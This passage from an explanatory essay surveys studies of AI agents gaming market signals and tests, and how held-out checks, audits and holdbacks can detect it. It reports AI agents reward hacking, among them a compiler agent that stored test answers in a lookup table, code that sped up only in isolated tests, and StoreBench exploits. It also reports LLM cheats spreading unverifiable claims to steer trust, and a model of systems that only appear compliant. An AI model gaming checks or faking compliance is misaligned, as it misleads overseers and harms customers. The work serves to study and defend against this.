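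Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds and added programs that always cheated. There were four from round 51, eight from round 101 and sixteen from round 151, when they made up nearly half the market. The agents could talk to each other in all eight versions of the market, and seven versions added another feature. The table shows an honest agent's average total gain in the first and last 50 rounds.

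| Added to the market | First 50 rounds, no cheats | Last 50 rounds, 16 cheats | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral program that can carry out trades | 359 | 407 | +13% |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 339 | 336 | −1% |
| A regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 0% |
| Nothing | 318 | 283 | −11% |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | +6% |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | −10% |
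| Formal complaints, for a fee | 206 | 189 | −8% |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | −15% |

With nothing added, the honest agents' gains fell by only 11%. Memory and the freedom to refuse seem to have protected them fairly well, partly because the cheats joined the market without replacing any honest agents.

Ng and Shen conclude that the neutral program, which they call mediation, works best. If both sides hand a trade to it, neither can cheat. But mediation was already ahead before the first cheat. They also present the rising gains under mediation as a sign of resilience, but the agents may have become better traders with practice. A run without cheats would help separate these explanations.

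They then replaced the programs in the mediated market with cheats that ran on DeepSeek-V3, and tried six versions of the cheats' instructions to find the most harmful one. Under that version, the cheats sent honest agents private messages that mentioned real trades and added claims nobody could check about the other party's motives, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for somebody else. In the 50 rounds after the cheats arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than when the cheats were the simpler programs. The messages were feedback sent to steer a learner, because they changed whom the agents trusted.

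Over the whole run, this version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%. The first version had increased them by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading. They ran each version only once, so random variation may account for much of both figures.

After each group of cheats arrived, honest agents learned within 10 to 20 rounds to avoid the newcomers or to trade with them only through mediation. This was probably easier than in a real market, because the cheats never kept their side of a deal. A profit-seeking opponent could trade honestly for fifty rounds to build trust, then cheat on a large order.

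### When the other side doesn't notice

People can punish an agent by leaving only if they realise that it has served them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people apparently didn't. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled for them without consulting them again. This happened in four parallel markets. Only the market in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5.

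A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, with the same seller and buyer both times, though the $38 sale was only simulated. This gap is an extreme case. On average, sellers got $2.68 more for the same item when Opus represented them, and buyers paid $2.45 less when it represented them. The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12%.

The average fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's, on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one side, 4 meant fair to both, and 7 meant unfair to the other. An average near 4 could mean that people thought most deals were fair, or that some deals seemed unfair to buyers and others to sellers.

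Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, but 28 people are too few to rule out that they noticed some difference. These participants could also compare their results side by side, whereas an ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made and is probably less likely to notice that another agent would have done better.

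A seller who is content with $38 for the bicycle has no reason to complain or change agents, so the developer of the weaker agent gets no corrective feedback. Even a seller who noticed might struggle to fix the problem with new instructions. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively saw no statistically significant improvement once Anthropic accounted for their higher initial asking prices. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the more expensive one gets better deals.

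In Chen and colleagues' simulated betting market, people represented by the stronger model had a 12.5-point advantage, equal to 0.67 standard deviations of individual profit. Chen and colleagues expect few people to notice such a gap, though they didn't test this. If profits follow a bell curve, a person with the stronger model would earn more than a person with the weaker one about 68% of the time. Someone who judged the models by comparing profits with one friend who used the other model would therefore pick the wrong one about a third of the time.

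If customers leave when they notice a loss, an agent trained on long-run profit will earn the most by taking as much as it can without their noticing. Nobody trained the agents in Project Deal to do this.

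## What makes a check held out, and how it wears out

An agent that takes as much as it can without its customers noticing will have good sales, loyal users and few complaints. To find out how it really treats them, someone has to measure value in a way that doesn't depend on what customers notice. For example, a marketplace could secretly order watch cases from its own sellers and have a laboratory test the material. A measurement like this is a *held-out check* if it meets three conditions:

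- Nobody gets a reward for a good result, including the agent, its developer and the seller.
- Neither the agent nor its counterparties can foresee the check or influence its result.
- The check depends on value through a different chain of causes from the signal, so that whatever inflates the signal doesn't also inflate the check.

A sales pitch can affect sales of watch cases by changing what buyers believe about the material, but it can't affect the laboratory result, which depends on the material itself.

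Few checks fully meet all three conditions. A marketplace has little reason to pay for laboratory tests if it never acts on the results, but once it removes sellers who fail, passing is worth money to them. That incentive does less damage if sellers can't tell test orders from ordinary ones, because then they can only be sure of passing by sending everyone a good case.

### New products, the same buyers

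Developers usually test a model on examples it hasn't trained on, as El and Zou did when they tested their sales agent on new products. The agent's higher sales carried over to these products, and so did the slight rise in misrepresentation. Sales of the new products couldn't reveal the misrepresentation, because the customers were the same kind as before and still couldn't check what they read.

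Suppose a pitch's sales are *S* = *V* + *G* + *N*, where *V* is how well the product serves customers, *G* is the effect of claims they can't check, and *N* is luck. Testing on new products draws new values of *V* and *N*. A pitch that was merely lucky loses its advantage, but an agent that has learned to falsely claim that products contain silicone keeps *G*. If training added 1 to *G* and nothing to *V*, sales would rise by 1 on old and new products alike. A laboratory test whose errors are unrelated to *G* would show no improvement. The developer therefore has to keep the measure, as well as the examples, out of training.

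*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on new examples with the same measure, using votes from real people. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a website asked two anonymous chatbots a question and voted for the better answer. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it before a new round of voting. Eight of the ten chatbots improved their ratings relative to an Nvidia chatbot that took part in both rounds. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise a chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

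Changes in ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores, although ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. One agent concluded that answer length was "the only lever" on votes. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points as its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508, but its benchmark results barely improved. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points, while its score on a test of giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

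These gains weren't necessarily gaming. An answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be useful, and the ratings already adjust for length and formatting. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot also became safer on the same test of harmful help. The agents had extra training time too, so the votes may not have caused all the changes. But the new votes alone would not have revealed that the MiniMax-trained chatbot had become more likely to help with harmful requests.

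### Surveys the agent has shaped, and audits sellers recognise

Suppose an assistant's maker emails a random sample of users after a month, asks whether the assistant served them well, and never uses the answers in training. The assistant has no information about the survey but can still influence the answers. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which learned to talk users out of their trips, would probably score well, because users who stayed at home would think they had changed their own minds. Their answers would rest on the same false belief as their original good ratings.

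The survey would catch an assistant that falsely claimed to have booked a flight, because the user would have gone to the airport by then. Whether a survey counts as held out therefore depends on the harm it is meant to detect. Answers about facts, such as whether the user travelled, are harder for the assistant to influence than answers about satisfaction. But if she stayed at home, someone still has to judge whether that was bad for her.

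An audit can also fail because sellers recognise it. Suppose a seller sends bad watch cases to a share *f* of ordinary customers, but recognises a share *d* of test orders and always sends good cases for those. The audit will find a failure rate of (1 − *d*)*f*. If half of ordinary customers get a bad case and the seller recognises 80% of test orders, the audit will find bad cases only 10% of the time. Placing more test orders of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but would not correct it towards the true rate of 50%.

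The seller doesn't need to be certain which orders are tests. If most test orders come from new accounts and only 5% of real customers have new accounts, the seller can send good cases to all new accounts at little cost. An AI agent can look for such patterns in thousands of past orders.

### How reuse wears a check out

Even a check that nobody can influence becomes less reliable with use. Suppose a developer has 1,000 audits, each of which checks whether a shopping agent picks the better of two products for a customer. She tests 100 variants of the agent, all of which pick at random, so each has a true success rate of 50%. Chance alone typically moves a variant's score about 1.6 percentage points from 50%. The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 times that far above 50%, or about 54%. On new audits, that variant would fall back to about 50%.

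A developer who remembers that she tried 100 variants can correct for this. Correcting is harder when she uses the results to design the next variant, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse. Suppose she reverses the choices of every variant that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. Each variant is now right slightly more than half the time on these audits by chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined agent would score about 60% on the same audits but still only 50% on new ones. With 400 variants, the combination would score about 69% on the same audits, compared with about 55% for the best single variant.

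A developer can do something similar without intending to if she spends a hundred rounds keeping whatever raises the score and dropping whatever lowers it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with random data. There were 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, and no variable was related to the outcome. An analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the outcome in both sets, combined them, and tested the combination on the held-out examples. It appeared to be over 63% accurate, although no method could really do better than 50%.

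### Revealing less with each test

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a *reusable holdout*, a program that stands between the developer and the held-out cases. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a variant, and the program compares its average score on the training cases with its average on the held-out cases.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
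3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the random data, this prevented the false 63%, but the reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, *n*, as long as the number of failed comparisons grows more slowly than *n*².

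*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions many times and a public ranking shows each team's best score. The method reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, the developer with 100 random variants would usually see 50% every time, so she couldn't tell which ones to reverse. But she also wouldn't see a real improvement of 3 points.

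Blum and Hardt prove that with their method, after *k* submissions scored on *n* test cases, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). In an ordinary public ranking, the error can grow with the square root of *k*. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a randomised version of the method that needs about 5.7 times as many cases to halve the error, compared with 8 times for the original.

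These guarantees hold even against a developer trying to exploit the ranking, so they require many cases. The table shows how many the proofs require for 95% confidence that the best variant's score is within 10 points of its true value. The first row uses a standard statistical bound.

| Method | 100 variants | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| New cases for every variant | 41,500 | 530,000 |
| Ladder with a 5-point margin | 40,000 | 50,000 |
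| Thresholdout with a budget of ten | 14 million | 17 million |

With 100 variants, the developer might as well collect new cases each time, which would also give her an accurate score for every variant. With 1,000 variants, the Ladder needs less than a tenth as many cases as collecting new ones each time. Thresholdout's proof requires far more cases than most marketplaces could audit, but Dwork and colleagues say its settings are not meant for direct use, and the looser settings in their experiment worked with 10,000 cases.

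Participants with several accounts also cause problems for the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Competitions usually ban multiple accounts, but someone who runs AI sales agents may be able to open fifty shops in an afternoon. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each position in the ranking instead of one for each team, so nobody needs to know who owns which account.

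### When the population changes

Both methods assume that the cases are drawn at random from a population that stays the same. A market that reacts to the agent breaks this assumption. A reusable holdout made of older listings would not have helped when bicycle sellers raised their asking prices to exploit the shopping agent's 20% rule.

Suppose the agent gets a good deal on 80% of both the training listings and the held-out ones, but on only 30% of current listings because sellers have adapted. Thresholdout would keep reporting 80%, because it compares only the two sets of old listings, and their results match. It would use little of its budget, so the developer would get no warning. Part of Dwork and colleagues' theory allows for cases that aren't independent of one another, but not for sellers who respond to the agent the developer chose.

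The number of times a developer has used a check is therefore only a partial guide to how worn it is. If sellers adapt within a week, a check based on last month's listings may be out of date before she first uses it.

### Visible and withheld scores in coding agents

Two recent studies measured how much AI agents' results on visible checks differ from their results on withheld ones. Both used programming tasks rather than markets, so no counterparties could adapt to the agents.

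Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small tool for reading data files to an entire operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might sort records into groups, while a hidden test might combine two tables and then group the result. Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as

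Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Three of the programs show what the gap can mean:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The first compiler in the table did no translation, because the agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. A search procedure kept whichever version passed the most visible tests, so it kept this one over the real compiler that the agent had written earlier.

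The database's gap is larger than the real compiler's, but the agent had not tried to cheat. It wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed to share information. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures of this kind were much more common. Part of the gap may also exist because combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

They tested this by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work when the visible tests checked for it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. A large gap therefore shows that visible results overstate quality, but it doesn't show why. A small gap doesn't prove that a program is good, since both sets of tests may miss the same fault.

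Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had them.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes using withheld results to choose between agents. For eight days, a program repeatedly rewrote the code of an AI research agent. Each new version worked on a set of tasks using visible scores, and the program kept it only if it beat the previous best on hidden data. It kept seven of 99 rewrites. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the previous best on the visible scores, so selecting on those scores would have favoured many versions that were no better on the hidden data.

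But because the hidden data had been used to select the surviving agents, they were no longer a held-out check on those agents. Srikanth and colleagues recognise this and tested the agents on tasks that had played no part in selection. In one, the agent had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips and could see only how fast each piece ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into programs that train AI models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code gained more than 2% in speed in the isolated test but crashed in real training or kept less than half of that gain.

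The original agent did this in 55% of cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years did it in 39%. The selection process had not directly rewarded lower rates of reward hacking.

The percentages describe a fall from about 21 cases to 12, out of 38, in a single line of descent. The definition may also count honest code as gaming if it happens not to suit real training. A version that achieved fewer gains in the isolated test would also have a lower rate, even if it was no more honest. The result is still some evidence that selecting agents on withheld results can reduce gaming on tasks outside the selection process. It is weaker evidence about markets, where sellers could respond to each new version and nobody has a full written specification of what customers want.

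### Secrecy against accountability

One of the hidden scoring programs in Srikanth and colleagues' study crashed if a solution failed a single test case, which made every other test case fail too. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch also affected the measurement used to select the agent, so it may explain part of the agent's better grade.

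A seller in a marketplace usually can't discover that a hidden check is faulty, let alone fix it. If the marketplace removes him for failing, he can't argue that the testing laboratory used the wrong case or standard. His competitors can't tell whether the marketplace holds its own products to the same standard. Undisclosed filters for wash trades are hard to challenge for the same reason.

The argument for secrecy is that sellers can learn from a published check what they can neglect. If they know that the laboratory tests the material of a watch case but not the clasp, they can save money on the clasp. Hiding the criteria withholds this information, but it also keeps honest sellers from learning what they should improve.

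SpecBench avoids some of this conflict by publishing the requirements and hiding only the tests. Every hidden test follows from the written specification. For each task, Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that passes all the hidden tests, which shows that the requirements can be met. A marketplace could publish a rule that goods must match their descriptions, while keeping secret which orders it will place and which claims it will test. Because sellers wouldn't know what would be checked, the cheapest way to prepare would often be to meet the standard.

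The marketplace could then show a seller who failed the check the order, the description and the laboratory result. Each explanation would reveal something about how the marketplace places test orders, such as the account or address it used. Thresholdout deducts from its budget after a failed comparison for much the same reason, because that is when it reveals the most about the held-out cases. A marketplace that explains its decisions therefore has to keep paying for new accounts and new tests.

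That expense seems justified when someone could lose their business by failing a check. A firm that uses a check only to choose between versions of its own agent has less need to explain the result to outsiders, so it can more reasonably keep the details secret. Some checks don't need secrecy. An electricity trader can tell a forecasting agent exactly how she will measure its accuracy, because the agent can't change tomorrow's weather.

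## Designing checks that keep market signals predictive

A shop that sells watch cases has to combine several checks on its sales agent, because each can reveal only some kinds of harm. It can't test the agent against a clear outcome, as a forecaster can test a forecast against the next day's weather. Together, the checks should show whether sales, attention or repeat use is still a *predictive signal*, meaning that higher readings still go with higher value.

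### Blind audits of claims and deliveries

In a blind audit, neither the agent nor the seller knows which conversations or orders are tests. An auditor can compare the agent's claims with the supplier's data sheet, which is cheap and would expose the claim about silicone that El and Zou's agent made up. Ordering and testing the product costs more, but it also reveals errors in the data sheet and shows whether the goods arrive. Auditors can also pose as customers. If an auditor asks for a watch case and none of the shop's cases fit that watch, an honest agent will say so.

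An agent can still pass the audit if it avoids false statements but pressures a hesitant customer or leaves out that the case scratches the screen. The audit also won't reveal harm to people outside the sale.

Audits of rare failures have to be large. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, as with El and Zou's Qwen model, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases she needs in each group is about

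*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.0091 and *p*₂ = 0.0143, *n* is about 6,700. El and Zou had 1,024 pitches in each group. With two independent samples of that size, an auditor would detect the rise only about one time in five.

If the checker makes mistakes, the audit must be even larger. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches and misses 10% of misleading ones would need to review more than twice as many pitches.

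A firm can check 13,400 conversations fairly cheaply with software, but 13,400 test orders at $10 each would cost $134,000. For deliveries, the firm may only need to show that failures are rare. If 300 randomly placed test orders all arrive in good condition, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orders go wrong, provided sellers can't recognise the tests.

### Asking buyers to choose again

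A firm can also tell some buyers the truth after the sale and let them reconsider. Take the buyer who paid $35 for a travel bag because the seller had exaggerated its quality. After a week, the firm gives her an independent test report and asks for the lowest price at which she would give the bag back. It then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least what she asked for, she returns the bag and receives the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the bag.

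She does best by answering honestly. If the bag is worth $20 to her and she asks for $30, she may miss a chance to return it for $28. If she asks for $10, she may have to give it up for $12. An honest answer of $20 shows that she lost $15 on the purchase.

Some buyers should get the same offer without the report, because people also change their minds for other reasons and often ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. If buyers without the report ask for $33 on average and buyers with it ask for $20, the $13 difference is the effect of the false claims.

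This method can also work for credence goods such as car repairs, if a second mechanic or other expert can judge them for the buyer. But a buyer can't take account of a fault that nobody has found, and she may not care about harm to others. If the agent has changed her tastes, her second choice will reflect the new ones.

### Waiting for delayed outcomes

Some harm appears only later, so a firm can keep long-term results out of the agent's reward and use them as a check. For example, it could ask after a year whether customers still use what they bought. But a firm that updates its agent every month can't wait a year before each update.

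Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose estimating the later result from several early ones. Let *Y* be the later outcome, *S* the early signals and *X* what the firm knew about the customer beforehand. The firm uses older data, in which it can observe both *S* and *Y*, to estimate the *surrogate index*

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

The index is the average later outcome for customers with given early signals and characteristics. The firm then gives the new agent to a random group of customers and compares their average index with everyone else's.

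Suppose the early signals are whether a customer visits the shop again within a month and whether she keeps the product past the refund deadline. In the older data, the share of customers still using the product after a year is 4 percentage points higher when 10 points more visit again, and 5 points higher when 10 points more keep the product. If the new agent raises the share who visit again by 5 points and the share who keep the product by 2, the index predicts that the share still using it after a year will rise by 3 points.

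This prediction relies on three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: which customers get the new agent is random, or at least random among customers with the same characteristics.
- *Surrogacy*: among customers with the same early signals and characteristics, those who had the new agent do no better or worse later than those who didn't.
- *Comparability*: the same early signals and characteristics go with the same later outcomes in the older data and in the experiment.

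Gaming can violate both surrogacy and comparability. Suppose the new agent raises repeat visits with coupons and prevents returns by ignoring refund requests. The early signals rise exactly as before, and the index still predicts a gain of 3 points, but nobody gets more use out of the product. A customer who kept her case because she liked it now looks the same in the data as one who couldn't return it.

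Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. They suggest adding another early signal, such as time spent on the seller's website. The prediction is then less likely to go wrong by accident, but an agent rewarded for an index of the two signals would have a reason to raise both.

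The firm also cannot test the three assumptions unless it observes both which agent a customer had and her later outcome, so it has to run at least some experiments to the end.

Athey and colleagues tested whether early results can predict later ones, using nine years of data from a job training programme in California. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using the other three. Six quarters of early results gave an estimate close to the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the later results. But employment is harder to inflate than clicks. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from an index of early results closely matched the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. This is encouraging for forecasting revenue, but revenue is itself only a signal of value.

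*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from online platforms and universities had learned from such comparisons. Most didn't regard reversals, in which a change looks good early but turns out badly, as a common problem. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

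The exceptions look a lot like gaming, though. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and pages made to carry advertisements. The group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

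Sigerson and colleagues also describe "metric gaming", where a team finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days and then sends people a notification every 7 days. The 95% from Netflix is therefore weak evidence about an agent trained to raise the early signal, because such an agent searches for the changes that break the relation between the signal and the later outcome.

### Holdback groups and Google's advertising

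A *holdback group* is a random group of customers who keep the old version of a product for months or years after everyone else gets the new one. Google used long experiments like this to find out how many ads to show.

Suppose a search page has two advertisements and each gets a click on 2% of visits, for a total of 4 clicks per 100 visits. Adding a third advertisement raises the total to 6. If people then learn to ignore advertisements and the rate for each falls to 1.2%, the three together get only 3.6 clicks, fewer than the original two did. A short test that ended before people learned to ignore the advertisements would show only the increase to 6.

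Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of what people learn is small compared with the immediate effect of an extra advertisement, which changes with the season and with other updates to the site. They used two methods to separate these effects.

One check is to end the experiment by showing both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw in the preceding months. But the results arrive only at the end.

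The other method is to take a fresh random sample each day from people who normally see the old page, and show them the new page for that day only. Google compared each day's sample with people who had seen the new page all along. Both groups see the same advertisements that day, so the comparison shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. The effects on smartphones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

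These experiments typically lasted about three months, which may be too short in other settings. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test at the music service Pandora in which advertising's effects could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Google's result also depended on users reacting in a way that eventually cost the company money. If people keep clicking on something that harms them, a holdback that measures only clicks will miss the harm. A firm can instead measure value directly, for example by asking both groups about their sleep or debts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using Facebook's existing holdout group to study how advertising affects users' welfare.

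Firms often keep giving new features to one group of users while the other group stays on the old version. The comparison then shows only the combined effect of all the changes, so several good changes can offset a harmful one and keep it from being noticed.

### Randomising whole markets or periods

A holdback works poorly when the new agent also affects customers who still have the old one. Suppose half the bicycle buyers in a city use the shopping agent that accepts any 20% discount. Sellers can't tell which buyers use it, so they raise the asking price from $100 to $125 for everyone. The other buyers haggle for themselves and also get 20% off. Everyone now pays $100 instead of $80, so a comparison of the two groups shows no difference.

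The developer could instead give the agent to every buyer in some randomly chosen cities and to nobody in the others. Comparing the cities would show the full $20. If there is only one market, the developer can switch the agent on and off for randomly chosen weeks, but this works only if sellers adjust quickly to each switch. A customer who lost trust in the market during a week with the agent may still distrust it a week later.

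Randomising by market requires more data because cases from the same market tend to resemble each other. If *m* cases come from each market and the correlation between two of them is ρ, the firm needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 20 markets in each group, even a correlation of 0.001 raises the 6,700 audits to about 10,100. With six markets in each group and the same correlation, no number of audits would be enough, because further cases from the same markets add too little information.

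The method also assumes that effects stay within each market. A seller who sets a single national price would spread the effects to the comparison cities.

### Testing with a deliberate exploiter

Developers can also write a program that tries to earn a high score without doing the job well. If it succeeds, the score is a poor guide to performance. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) used this method in a simulation where an AI agent runs an online clothing shop, usually for 30 to 45 days. Growth in the shop's net assets makes up 70% of the score, reliable shipping and returns 20%, and attendance 10%.

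They looked for exploits in 756 early trials and in the simulation's code. These are some of the ones they found:

- Attendance was the share of periods the agent had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks. Periods after quitting now count as absence.
- Any refund above a minimum share of the price counted as fully resolving a return, so the best policy was to refund 80 cents on the dollar. Credit now depends on the share refunded.
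- Customers responded to the median price of all sizes, including sizes that were out of stock. An agent could list a cheap size it didn't have and charge more for the others. Only sizes in stock now count.

For each exploit, Raghuvanshi and colleagues changed the simulation and added a test that runs whenever the code changes. They also gave all the exploits to an "exploiter" program. After the fixes, it scored 0.04 on average, less than a program that did nothing (0.10). Three honest trading programs scored between 0.46 and 0.76.

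Two of the nine entries in their catalogue are faults that penalized honest agents. In one, the system rounded full refunds up by a fraction of a cent and the payment provider rejected them, while refunds that were too small went through. An agent trained on the resulting score could have learned to underpay customers because full refunds failed.

The exploiter can only replay exploits that somebody has already found. In a modest test for undiscovered ones, Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran 600 episodes of simple automated search in one scenario. The best episode scored 0.40, well below the 0.72 needed to pass, but a capable agent might find an exploit that simple search missed. A firm could add an opponent that learns from its own profit, as Wang, Politi and colleagues did. StoreBench also keeps its simulator private, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from looking for more exploits.

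| Check | What the firm withholds | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | Which conversations and orders are tests | False claims, faulty or missing goods | Pressure, omissions, costs to outsiders |
| Choosing again | The offer to reconsider, until after the sale | Purchases that depended on false beliefs | Undiscovered faults, changed tastes |
| Delayed outcome | Later results, which stay out of the reward | Harm that takes time to appear | Harm after the deadline, and gaming if the firm only predicts the outcome |
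| Holdback group | The new agent, from some customers | Slow changes in behaviour | Effects that reach both groups |
| Randomised markets or periods | The new agent, from whole markets or for whole periods | Sellers' reactions and changes in prices | Small effects, effects that spread between markets |
| Deliberate exploiter | The scoring rules and the list of exploits | Known ways to score well without doing the job | Exploits nobody has found |

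### When a check fails

A firm should first make sure the check is sound, since a fault like the rejected refunds can make honest agents look bad. If the result holds up on new cases, the firm can re-estimate how value depends on the signal, give the signal less weight, or stop rewarding it.

Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers by predicting their quality *V* from a signal *S*. It multiplies the signal by a weight *w*, and sellers inflate the signal more when the weight is higher, so *S* = *V* + *wG*, where *G* is a seller's ability to game. If *V* and *G* are independent standard normal variables, the prediction *wS* has an average squared error of

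(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

| How the marketplace chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A marketplace that gives the signal full weight does no better than one that ignores it. Repeatedly refitting the weight removes most of the error. The first refit gives a best weight of 0.5. Sellers respond by gaming the signal less, which raises the best weight to 0.8, and with further refits the weight settles at 0.68.

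The marketplace does slightly better by choosing a lower weight and keeping it. Frankel and Kartik make the general argument for this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Using the data slightly less barely reduces accuracy, while the drop in gaming makes the data themselves more accurate. The lower weight is hard to keep because, once sellers have adjusted to 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data better. A marketplace that keeps refitting the weight will end up back at 0.68.

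When a signal no longer correlates with value, or correlates negatively with it, the firm should stop rewarding the signal, although it can keep recording it.

### When penalties are too strong

A marketplace could also penalise agents that fail an audit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how such penalties affect which AI systems people keep and copy. In the model, a system is penalised by losing a share of its copies when humans judge it to be serving itself.

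In the example, a system that complies with the humans' wishes loses 10% of its copies, and one that only appears to comply loses 15%. Humans misjudge compliant and openly self-serving systems 10% of the time, but systems that only appear to comply always pass. The table shows how fast each type multiplies relative to a self-serving system that faces no penalty.

| Penalty | Openly self-serving | Compliant | Only appears compliant |
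|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, the penalty is too small to be worth avoiding. A penalty above it does more harm to compliant systems that humans misjudge, while systems that only appear compliant never incur it. A fourth type, which loses 20% by escaping human control, never does best in this example.

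Lo and Zhao describe such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has measured these costs for agents in a market. Still, their formula suggests that a marketplace should improve its checks before raising its penalties. If humans misjudged fewer than about 5.6% of systems in this example, compliance would be the better strategy even under the maximum penalty. Making it more expensive to fake compliance, for instance with test orders that sellers can't recognise, would also raise the upper limit. A right of appeal would help too, if it mainly corrected penalties against honest sellers.

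### A protocol for a selling agent

Suppose a shop sells accessories through an AI agent in 40 cities and wants to replace the agent with a version trained to sell more. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

1. *Measure the baseline.* The current agent makes 40 sales per 1,000 visitors, and 0.91% of its conversations contain a false claim. Buyers who learn all the facts and then choose again value their purchase at an average of $5 more than they paid. Buyers therefore gain $200 per 1,000 visitors.
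2. *Write down the decision rule.* The shop does this before the trial and gives the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. Nobody then has to weigh testers' doubts against good figures at the last minute, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.
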